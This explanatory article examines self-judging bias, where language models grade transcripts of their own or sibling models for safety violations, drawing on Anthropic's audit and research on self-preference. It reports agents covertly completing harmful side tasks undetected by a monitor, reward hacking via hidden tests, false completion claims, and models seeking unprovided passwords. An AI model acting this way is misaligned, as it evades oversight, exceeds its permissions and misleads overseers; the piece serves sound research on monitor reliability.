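# Self-Judging Bias When Language Models Classify Their Own Misbehavior

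## What does it mean for a model to judge its own misbehavior?

In self-judging, a language model reviews its own conduct or that of a closely related model. The practice developed around agents, which are language models that work toward a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. An agent may break rules along the way, for example by looking up the answers to a test it should have solved, reporting an unfinished job as finished, or entering a computer system without permission. Conduct that breaks a stated safety rule is called a violation. Before releasing a new model, developers want to know how often it commits violations.

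To find out whether an agent misbehaved, someone has to read its transcript, the full log of a run. The transcript holds the messages, the tool calls and their results, and, if the developer keeps it, the chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers). People can read only a small share of transcripts, so developers give most of them to a judge, a language model that reads a transcript and scores or categorizes it. The judge often belongs to the same model family as the agent, meaning that one developer made both and that they share training data, methods or ancestry. Such a judge may miss violations that a judge from outside the family would catch.

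### From a run to a published rate

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a safety report called a system card with its major releases. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, came out on September 1 and describes a judging pipeline called the automated behavioral audit.

The audit starts from a list of about 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten. An "investigator" model takes a scenario and tries to draw bad behavior out of the model under test. It writes the standing instructions, plays the user, and either makes up the results of tool calls or connects the tested model to a real but isolated computer. It can rewind and start again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions for each model it tests.

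Each session leaves a transcript, and what the transcript contains limits what any judge can find in it. Another test in the same card gives a sense of how much this matters. Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to carry out a harmful side task in secret while it did its main job, and had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the logs. With the agent's reasoning hidden from the reader, Mythos 5.1 finished the side task undetected in about 25% of attempts. With the reasoning visible the figure was 16–17%. (Anthropic had searched for the instructions that made the agent stealthiest, so these are closer to worst cases than to typical ones.)

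Next, the judge receives the transcript and a rubric, which lists the behaviors to look for and what counts as each. The audit's rubric has several dozen entries. One covers actions the model takes without the human approval they require, and another covers false claims that a task is complete. The judge scores every transcript on every entry that could possibly apply, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda.

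For most entries, Anthropic then averages the scores over all sessions and prints the average, on a ten-point scale, beside those of earlier models. Scores can also be converted into a rate using a cutoff. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an example from the card for Mythos 5.2, the successor released in November. A judge scored audit transcripts from 1 to 10 on whether the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A cutoff of 5 or 7 could have produced a different percentage with no change in the model's behavior.

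In other cases the judge answers yes or no. To measure cheating during training, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 identify episodes in which a model looked for answers or hidden tests outside the task's materials, and decide whether the attempt had earned a reward. Based on Opus 4.8's verdicts, the rate on one large group of coding tasks was about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier Claude models.

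Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's previous model, was the judge in the audit of its successor, Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 and a "helpful-only" variant of it, without the usual safeguards, also questioned the new model as investigators. Anthropic uses the audit's scores outside the card, too. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the launch announcement for a model released three weeks later, calls the audit Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test and advertises the best scores of any model to date.

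### Why developers use their own models

The most obvious reason to use a model as the judge is that there are often too many transcripts for people to read. For the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, and its experts read hundreds. Searches through old logs can also be large, as in the review of past cybersecurity tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

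Using a model to judge transcripts saves people a lot of reading. Suppose each transcript is 100,000 tokens (word fragments) long, or about 75,000 words. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives an input price of $8 per million tokens, so the judge's reading costs 80 cents per transcript, or $8,000 for 10,000 transcripts. A person reading 250 words a minute would need five hours per transcript, or 50,000 hours for all 10,000, which is about 25 years of full-time work.

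Developers use a model as judge because it is a cheap way to read sessions, but another company's model would be cheap too. They prefer their own partly for confidentiality. Audit sessions at Anthropic can include copies of the company's internal code and real sessions from its own staff. To use an outside judge, Anthropic would have to send this material to a competitor or run the competitor's model in-house, which is possible only if the competitor releases the weights.

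A judge also has to be capable enough to understand what the agent did. Anthropic checked its computer-use training tasks for loopholes with older, weaker models, which missed exploits that turned up later, during the training of Mythos 5.1. A subsequent audit flagged around half of these environments because they rewarded hacking or left openings for it. The parallel is loose because the older models were looking for loopholes rather than reading transcripts, but a judge that cannot think of an exploit will probably have trouble recognizing one in a log. A frontier developer has few models of equal strength to choose from, and its own are the most readily available. The case for a strong judge is limited, though, because Anthropic also found that weaker models catch more of the loopholes when they get more computing time and better prompts.

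But one critic of the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier release, argued that when models from the same training pipeline agree, this may show only that they are consistent with each other, not that their verdict is right. Such models tend to reason in similar ways, and Claude Opus 4.7 was used at nearly every stage of the Opus 4.8 assessment. It summarized Opus 4.8's training transcripts and scored how well Opus 4.8 kept to the constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. A helpful-only variant of Opus 4.7 also served as one of the two investigators in the audit.

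Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases, and it pointed to a test in which a judge grades transcripts with and without being told that Claude wrote them. If the grades hardly differ, favoritism is small. But if judge and agent share a mistaken idea about what is acceptable, the judge will make the same mistake in both cases, and the test won't detect it.

This argument seems logically sound, but it is only about what the evidence fails to rule out, and it comes with no example of a violation that Opus 4.7 missed for this reason. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, also examined Opus 4.8 using their own methods. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic's models still did most of the auditing. The later card for Mythos 5.1 adds little on this question. In it, Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots of the audit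 and says there are others. All seven concern the scenarios and none concerns the judge. Examples include too few very long tasks and too little testing in languages other than English.

### How close the judge stands to the agent

"The model judges itself" can describe quite different arrangements. In the closest, the model judges an action in the same conversation in which it acted. For example, a coding agent changes a file and is asked in the next message whether the change was safe. Its earlier turns are still in its context, presented as its own.

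A developer can instead paste the transcript into a new conversation, or fresh context, as material to read. The judge is still the same model, but nothing in the layout presents the actions as its own. Anthropic has done this in the audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary page on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company had previously used a variant of the preceding model so that no model would grade itself. For Mythos Preview it used both the older Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself, and it found no sign of self-favoring, because the scores followed the same trends with either one as investigator. This is mild reassurance about a model grading itself, but both are Claude models, so the result does little to rule out leniency that the whole family might share.

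Judging a sibling model is one step removed from self-judgment, as when Mythos 5 judges Mythos 5.1. Anthropic went further and had Mythos 5 review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment, with access to much of the company's internal discussion. The model's report described the draft as accurate and candid, with some reservations about what it left out. The report ended by noting that Mythos 5 was a different model from the ones under evaluation, which is true, but Anthropic had trained all of them.

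The most distant judge is a model from another developer, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models reading a Claude transcript. Even this judge is only partly independent, because developers train on much of the same public internet, and two models can learn the same bad habit from it.

### The ways a judge can go wrong

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Recall is the share of real violations it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean transcripts it flags. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, so neither number is very informative on its own.

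Low recall can have several causes, and people often run them together under the name of "bias":

- **Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. A model grades two equally good summaries and gives its own an 8 and the other a 7. No rule has to be broken for this to happen.
- **Self-attribution bias** is a tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the judge's own. An agent deletes a backup, and in the same chat rates the deletion as low-risk. Shown the identical deletion as another agent's work, it rates the risk as high.
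- **General leniency** is a tendency to pass too many violations, whoever committed them. A judge might treat every false report of "all tests pass" as an honest slip.
- **Same-family leniency** is the extra tendency to pass violations by the judge's own family, on top of its general leniency. The judge flags a forged approval by an outside agent and passes the same forgery by a sibling.
- **Shared blind spots** are kinds of violation that neither judge nor agent recognizes as such. Both regard guessing a password as normal troubleshooting, so the agent guesses and the judge sees nothing to report.

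General leniency is sometimes deliberate. Anthropic built a detector to catch models lying about their own work, and designed it to flag only clear-cut cases. This reduces false alarms but lets some real lies through.

Something like the password example has also happened in practice. When Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen but provided no password, every production Claude model tried to obtain credentials in 100% of runs. Some training tasks had been accidentally rewarding this behavior, and manual review first uncovered the problem. A habit shared by a whole model family doesn't prove that the family's judges overlook it, but a shared blind spot would do the most damage in that situation.

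### What a biased judge does to the numbers

Suppose two model families each commit 100 violations in 10,000 runs, a true rate of 1%. The judge, a model from one of these families, catches 60 of its own family's violations and 80 of the other family's. We assume for now that it never flags a clean transcript.

| Judge | Agent's family | Real violations | Flagged | Recall | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
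| Lenient to its own family | Outsider | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0.8% |
| Lenient to its own family | Judge's own | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.6% |
| Lenient to everyone | Outsider | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.6% |
| Lenient to everyone | Judge's own | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.6% |

With the first judge, equal conduct produces reported violation rates of 0.8% for the competitor and 0.6% for the judge's own family, which therefore looks a quarter safer. The judge's family would still look safer if it behaved somewhat worse. At 60% recall, 120 violations would give it a reported rate of 0.72%, and it would need about 133 to reach the competitor's 0.8%.

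If a judge catches 60% of the violations from each of two model families, both reported rates will be too low, but the ratio between them will be correct. For example, true rates of 1.2% and 1% would be reported as 0.72% and 0.6%. Anyone who takes the reported rates for the true ones will underestimate the danger.

Anthropic warns that the audit's scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on the mix of scenarios. Nearly all the comparisons it draws from them are between Claude models. If a Claude judge is equally lenient toward all Claude models, its leniency doesn't change their order, and the same holds for the cheating rates of 0.06% and 0.12–0.44%. The order may be wrong if the judge is more lenient toward closely related Claude models than toward distant ones. Even equal leniency toward Claude models could distort a comparison with another developer's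 model scored by the same judge.

False positives can make a judge's leniency harder to see. If *p* is the true violation rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, the reported rate is *pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Suppose the first judge also flags 1% of clean transcripts from either family. That adds 99 false alarms from the 9,900 clean runs in each family, and the reported rates become 1.79% and 1.59%. Both are well above the true 1%, even though the judge misses 20% of real violations in one family and 40% in the other. The relative gap between the reported rates also shrinks from 25% to 11%, although the judge is as lenient as before.

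We also can't tell what caused the gap between 80 and 60 from these numbers alone. Suppose a judge has no favoritism, catches 80% of everyone's ordinary violations, and never notices password guessing. If 25 of its own family's 100 violations are password guesses, it catches 80% of the other 75, which is 60. If the outsider's agents never guess passwords, it catches 80 of their 100. These results match the table's first two rows. Removing the family's name from the transcripts would not change them, but a judge that recognized password guessing as a violation would catch most of the missing cases.

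## Do language models favor their own outputs?

Most of the evidence on self-preference comes from tests of chatbots, in which a language model acts as a judge and picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, such as two summaries, translations or solutions to a math problem. None of the studies in this section asked a judge to find a violation in a transcript. A judge reading an agent's log usually has nothing to compare it with, and must decide whether the agent broke a rule rather than which of two answers is better.

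Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for an apparent tendency of early model judges to favor their own answers. They had six models answer 80 questions and compared the verdicts of model judges with those of people. GPT-4's verdicts gave GPT-4 a win rate 10% higher than the human verdicts did, and Claude-v1's gave Claude-v1 a win rate 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favored some other models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data couldn't settle whether the bias existed. A clean test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which they saw no easy way to do.

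In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) suspected that a judge favors its own text, even when nobody tells it which text that is, because it recognizes its own writing. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then showed each model pairs of summaries and asked either which one it had written or which one was better. The score was the probability that the model assigned to its own summary, averaged over both orders because the models often changed their answer when the order was reversed (GPT-4 in 25% of cases, Llama 2 in 89%). Without any special training, GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Human raters preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, smaller margins than GPT-4 gave itself.

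Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on labeled examples to identify their own summaries. With 500 training articles, accuracy passed 90%. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, and training on one collection of news articles carried over to the other. As a control, they trained other copies on unrelated properties of the text, such as its length and number of vowels. These copies showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference, so the link doesn't depend on recognition training, but some third property could be affecting both scores. They warned that the correlation doesn't prove a cause.

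They also tested this more directly by labeling each summary with its source, sometimes truthfully and sometimes with the labels swapped. On one of the two collections, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary was labeled with their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either one.

### Recognition or familiarity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that a judge could favor its own outputs without recognizing them. It may give higher scores to text it finds predictable, and its own text tends to be more predictable to it than other models' text. They measured predictability with perplexity, which is calculated from the probability a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If a text has *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is exp(−(ln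 *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*). When every token gets a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model.

Wataoka and colleagues used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference, 0.52, was their measure of GPT-4's bias, and it was the largest among the eight models they tested. Three of the eight had negative values, meaning that they underrated their own answers.

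Next they sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and checked how often the judge chose the more predictable one. Of the six models for which they could calculate perplexity, four favored predictable text more strongly than people did. Four of the six also chose their own text about as often as other models' text when the difference in perplexity was the same. The main limitation is that Wataoka and colleagues couldn't get perplexity values for GPT-4, so they never tested their explanation on the judge with the strongest bias.

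The two accounts predict different things:

| Situation | If judges recognize themselves | If judges reward familiar text |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own answer, phrased in a way it finds surprising | Favored | Not favored |
| Another model's answer that the judge finds predictable | Not favored | Favored |
| The judge learns who wrote each answer | Stronger favoritism | Little change |

Only the familiarity explanation extends naturally to sibling models. Similar training data may be enough to make a sibling's text predictable to a judge, even if the judge doesn't mistake the text for its own. In that case, hiding the author's name would do little to reduce the bias.

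Later tests weakened the recognition account in its simplest form. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) had ten models write 1,000 short texts and 1,000 longer ones, then asked every model whether it had written each text. Each model had written a tenth of them, so always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the longer ones. When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Their reasoning often linked good writing with those two families.

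St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether models can recognize their own text. They tested up to 21 models and found that the results depend heavily on the test format. Models recognize their own text better when they compare two texts than when they see only one, and generally better when the text appears in a user's message than when it appears as the model's own earlier turn.

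In every format, models tended to claim the text they thought was better. They recognized their own answers easily when the rival was a weaker model, but scored below chance when the rival was stronger. When models compared two texts side by side, their recognition scores also correlated closely with how often they rated their own text as better (R² between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the task). This suggests that a model first judges a text to be good and then concludes that it must have written it, which is the reverse of the order Panickssery and colleagues had proposed.

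Recognition may still play a part. St. Amand and colleagues estimated that most models would still do somewhat better than chance at recognizing their own text when the alternative came from an equally strong model. When they trained three models to recognize their own text, the rate at which those models preferred it in paired comparisons rose by a median of 25 percentage points. So training for recognition can produce self-preference, as Panickssery and colleagues had found. But developers don't normally train judges this way, and for ordinary judges familiarity seems the more likely explanation.

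### When the judge's own answer is better

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own answers. If we measure bias by counting how often each model picks its own answers, the best model will look the most biased even if all its verdicts are correct.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers: 500 math problems, multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge, and coding tasks with automatic tests. Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The comparisons were informative when exactly one of the two answers was correct, because a judge's vote for its own answer was then either right or wrong.

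When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B, a large model from Alibaba, chose its own answer on these math problems, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because the model's own answer was seldom wrong. Suppose the judge's own answer is correct on 95 of 100 problems, and it votes for itself on all 95 and on 86% of the other five, or about 4.3. Then 95 of its 99.3 votes for itself, or 95.7%, are correct. The judge looks reliable by overall accuracy, even though it misses 86% of its own mistakes. Of the research on judging quality, this result is the most relevant to judging misbehavior, where the judge's task is to catch the mistakes.

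Across the eleven judges, the models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging, but on math and factual questions they more often favored their own answers when those answers were wrong. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that judges did this less when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and that models trained to reason at length did it least.

Many tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "gold judgments", the combined verdicts of three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3). It measures bias as the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the gold judgments give the same answers. By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated itself against Llama-3.1-70B, giving its own answers a win rate of 52.3% when the gold judgments gave them 54.5%. Llama,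 as judge, gave Qwen only 50.0%, so comparing the two models' verdicts without the gold judgments would have suggested mild favoritism by Qwen.

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues model the probability that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + *b*), where δ is the true difference in quality, *b* is the bias toward its own answer, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick that answer with probability σ(δ), and the measure averages the difference between the two probabilities. The result still depends on the quality gap. A bias of 0.5 adds 12 percentage points when the answers are equally good (62% instead of 50%), but less than 2 when the judge's own answer is far better (97.1% instead of 95.3% at δ = 3). Two judges with the same bias can therefore get quite different scores if one faces stronger opponents.

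The gold judges are also only a stand-in for human judgment. On 100 questions, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, although the overall win rates were close (66% from the gold judges and 63% from the annotators).

By this measure, larger models were less biased. The very small Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated its answers by 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, while the much larger Qwen2.5-14B overrated its own by only 2.1 points. But a judge could get a score as high as the small model's without favoring itself. A model too weak to tell good answers from bad might pick at random, which would give its own answers a win rate of about 50%. If the gold judges gave those answers a win rate of 10%, the measured bias would be about 40 points.

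### The Evaluator Quality Baseline

Language model judges accept wrong answers even when they didn't write them. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten math questions from two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. If it had written one of those wrong answers itself, the same error would have counted as self-preference.

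Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for question difficulty with what they call the Evaluator Quality Baseline. They start with a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer from another model, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer anyway. Then they replace the judge's answer with a third model's answer that also lost to the reference, and record the probability that the judge votes for that one. The question is as hard for the judge as before, but the judge no longer has an answer of its own to favor. They count as self-preference only the amount by which the first probability exceeds the second.

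In an invented example with four questions, the judge and the third model answer every question wrong, and the reference answers are all right.

| Question | Probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Probability of voting for the third model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
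| Average | 0.55 | 0.45 | +0.10 |

Earlier methods would show the judge siding with its own wrong answers 55% of the time. But it also sides with wrong answers from another source 45% of the time, so at most 10 points can be favoritism. A paired *t*-test divides this average difference by its standard error. Here, 0.10 divided by about 0.054 is 1.85, which is too low to rule out chance with four questions. With ten times as many questions and the same pattern of differences, the value would exceed 6.

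Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to 37,448 judging queries with 16 models, re-creating the experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, both Chen groups, and a fourth study on reworded answers. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the judge evaluated another model's bad answer, which leaves 10.4% that could be real favoritism.

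The average hides large differences between judges:

| Judge and task | Average probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over the baseline, in points | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |
| Gemma-2-9B, general instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 | 324 |
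| Qwen2.5-72B, math | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model that chose at random earlier, picked its own worse answers almost exactly half the time. It did the same with other models' worse answers, so the very large bias it showed when measured against the gold judgments was probably just an inability to judge.

More surprisingly, on the news summaries that made GPT-4 the best-known example of self-preference, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged other models' inferior summaries more generously than their own inferior ones. This removes much of the evidence that the models had the bias before they were trained to recognize their own outputs. It doesn't overturn the finding that this training raises self-preference, which comes from a separate experiment.

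For several of the larger models, an excess of around 20 points remained. Qwen2.5-72B's 20 points on math come from only 20 cases, because a strong model gives few wrong answers to study. The 54.1% is well below the 86% that Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues reported for the same model. Chen and colleagues counted final verdicts, while Roytburg and colleagues averaged vote probabilities, which may explain part of the gap. The effect of reasoning before the verdict also became less clear, since it reduced self-preference for some models but increased it for others, particularly in the Qwen family.

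The baseline also has weaknesses. Two answers that both lose to the reference can still differ in quality, especially on open-ended tasks, where a losing answer may be anything from slightly dull to nonsense. Roytburg and colleagues tried stricter matching, such as using only third-model answers with the same error as the judge's, and got similar results with more noise. If the third model belongs to the judge's own family, the control also removes any favoritism toward that family, because it affects both votes. It likewise removes any general preference for predictable text. The 10.4% therefore estimates how much more a judge favors itself than it favors other models. It is weak evidence about same-family leniency, which other researchers have tried to isolate with regressions.

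When models judge violations, the larger part of the measured self-preference, which the baseline removes, may matter more than the part that remains. A model that can't recognize what is wrong with its own answer probably won't recognize what is wrong with another model's similar answer either. Subtracting these misses as noise makes sense for measuring whether a judge is fair, but not for estimating how many errors it will miss.

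### Newer judges

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight more recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practicing doctors had submitted to a medical search service, then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one.

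The main measure of bias is the average rank that the seven outside judges gave an answer minus the rank that the answer's own model gave it. If the outside judges rank an answer fifth on average and its own model ranks it third, the bias is +2. Both ranks are for the same answer, so writing better answers does not by itself raise a model's bias score.

All eight judges favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked the same answers at about 4.7. Qwen 3.8 27B had the smallest bias, at 0.32 places.

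Counting wins alone would have given a different picture of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but its bias was only 0.97 because the other judges also ranked it near the top. Qwen 3.8 27B would have looked modest because it beat just 18.8% of its competitors in its own rankings, but the other judges ranked its answers even lower.

The average of 1.22 places slightly overestimates how far a judge moves its own answer. When a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes other models' answers down, which makes those models look more self-favoring when they rank their own work. In a list of eight, each place that a judge moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down by an average of one-seventh of a place. If the judges would otherwise agree, the true shift is about 1.07 places.

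Random error is a bigger worry. A judge that ranked at random would put its own answer at 4.5 on average. The other judges ranked Qwen 3.8 27B's answers around seventh, so even a little randomness in Qwen's own rankings would move its answers up and look like favoritism. Its 0.32 may therefore reflect only random error. Randomness can't explain the result for Claude Opus 5, whose answers the others ranked near the top, because it would have moved those answers down. It also doesn't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers the others ranked close to the middle. At least some of these judges, then, consistently rank their own answers higher than other capable models do.

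The cause could still be a difference in taste, since a model writes the sort of answer it considers good and then judges by the same standard. Ansari and colleagues had not finished a blinded review by physicians, so in some cases the model may be right and the other seven wrong.

They also repeated 200 of the questions with the author's name on every answer, and the bias fell by 0.09 places, or about 8%. It should have risen if judges favored themselves because they knew which text was theirs, so the result fits the familiarity account better than the recognition account. It differs from the result of Panickssery and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 followed swapped labels in one of their two collections. Dropping the scoring criteria also made little difference, with an average bias of 1.26 places in a test of 100 questions.

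The judges ranked answers from the two models in their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Because this average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, Ansari and colleagues caution that they can't separate family favoritism from self-favoritism.

In a second experiment, which is a little closer to reading transcripts, the eight models played doctors in 200 simulated consultations and then ranked the conversations. The average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and showed no clear change as the judges saw more of each conversation, from two messages up to eight. An agent's transcript can run to hundreds of steps, though, and the judges were still rating the quality of medical advice rather than looking for misbehavior.

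### Does a more capable judge have less bias?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether 20 models favor their own answers. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored all the answers to 100 questions on a ten-point scale. Yang and colleagues kept pairs of answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points, so that neither answer was clearly better. Each of the 20 models judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders, and counted as favoring itself only if it chose its own answer both times.

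A judge might often choose its own answer in both orders simply because it is decisive. To correct for that, Yang and colleagues showed it pairs of equally good answers from two other models, picked one answer in each pair in advance as the target, and recorded how often the judge chose the target in both orders. They subtracted this rate from the rate at which the judge chose its own answer. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of its comparisons and the target in 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. At the other end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in only 19.3% and the target in 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points.

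Of the 20 models, eight favored their own outputs, nine favored others' outputs, and three showed almost no preference either way. One of those three, the small Llama-3.2-3B, showed almost no preference because it failed to judge at all. It almost never picked the same answer after the two swapped places.

This is why Yang and colleagues also tested whether each judge could pick the better answer when the difference in quality was large. Thirteen models did so at least 80% of the time. With a cutoff of 8 points in either direction, six of these thirteen favored themselves, four favored others and three did neither. The quality of a model's own answers didn't predict its bias either. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model from the same company, both wrote good answers, but the first showed almost no bias and the second favored itself by 22.6 points.

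Ansari and colleagues saw no link with answer quality either. The models that wrote the best and worst answers both had smaller biases than GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked in the middle. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues did find that bias falls with model size, but part of that trend probably comes from very small models that can't judge. Roytburg and colleagues corrected for this and found that the remaining bias was often largest in the bigger models. A more capable judge makes fewer mistakes overall, which is a good reason to use one for most purposes, but it doesn't reliably prevent favoritism.

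The measurements by Yang and colleagues depend on which pairs of answers the two scoring models rate as equal. Three human experts agreed with these automatic ratings in 79.8% of cases on a deliberately difficult set of answers. If the scoring models undervalue a quality that a judge favors in its own answers, the judge will seem biased even when its preference reflects a real difference.

Yang and colleagues also had four of the models that favored themselves choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the winner. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average. Dropping the criteria in the medical study made no difference, but the judges in that study scored each answer on its own instead of comparing two answers on each criterion.

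In the 20-model study by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored other models' answers, while in the medical study both newer Claude models favored their own answers in the rankings. Even there, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its own answers slightly lower scores than the other judges did, though it ranked them higher. The two studies used different models, questions and measures, and any of these differences could be enough to reverse the direction of the bias.

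## Does a model rate its own harmful actions as safer?

A model that prefers its own answer may have written the better one, which makes self-preference hard to measure. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having a model rate the same action more than once, changing only where the action appeared in the conversation. Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own output than when a user presented it.

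In an earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, researchers forced models to click a phishing link and then asked how risky the click was. The models rated it 20% less risky than when they judged the same click in isolation.

### The same action in three places

A conversation with a chat model alternates between user turns, which hold what a person writes, and assistant turns, which hold what the model writes. Khullar and colleagues put the action in one of three places. For a piece of code, the formats looked like this:

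| Format | Where the code appears | What the user asks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | In a user turn, in a fresh context | Rate this proposed code |
| Previous turn | In the model's own earlier turn | Now rate the code above |
| Same turn | In the same reply as the rating | Write the code, then rate it |

For each action *i*, the effect of the format is Δ(*i*) = *r*_self(*i*) − *r*_base(*i*), where *r*_base is the rating in the baseline format and *r*_self is the rating when the action appears as the model's own. If the model gives some code a correctness score of 4 in a fresh context and 7 in its own conversation, Δ is +3. On a risk scale, a lenient judge gives lower scores, so the bias makes Δ negative.

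The same model rates the same action both times, which isolates the effect of presentation. Blind spots affect both ratings equally, so this measure can't detect them.

Khullar and colleagues also varied where the action came from. In the on-policy tests, the model rated an action it had generated itself. In the off-policy tests, they inserted an action from another source into the conversation as if the model had written it, which is called prefilling. They report testing ten models, though their list has eleven, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. They tried several wordings of the baseline request, such as "judge this fairly", and these made little difference.

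### Wrong code and insecure code

The first set of tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with automatic tests. Khullar and colleagues chose problems that a weaker model, LLaMA-70B, had failed to solve, so that wrong solutions would be common and plausible. A model wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code) and rated its correctness. The tests showed whether the patch worked.

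They measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a judge that rates every working patch above every failing one scores 1.

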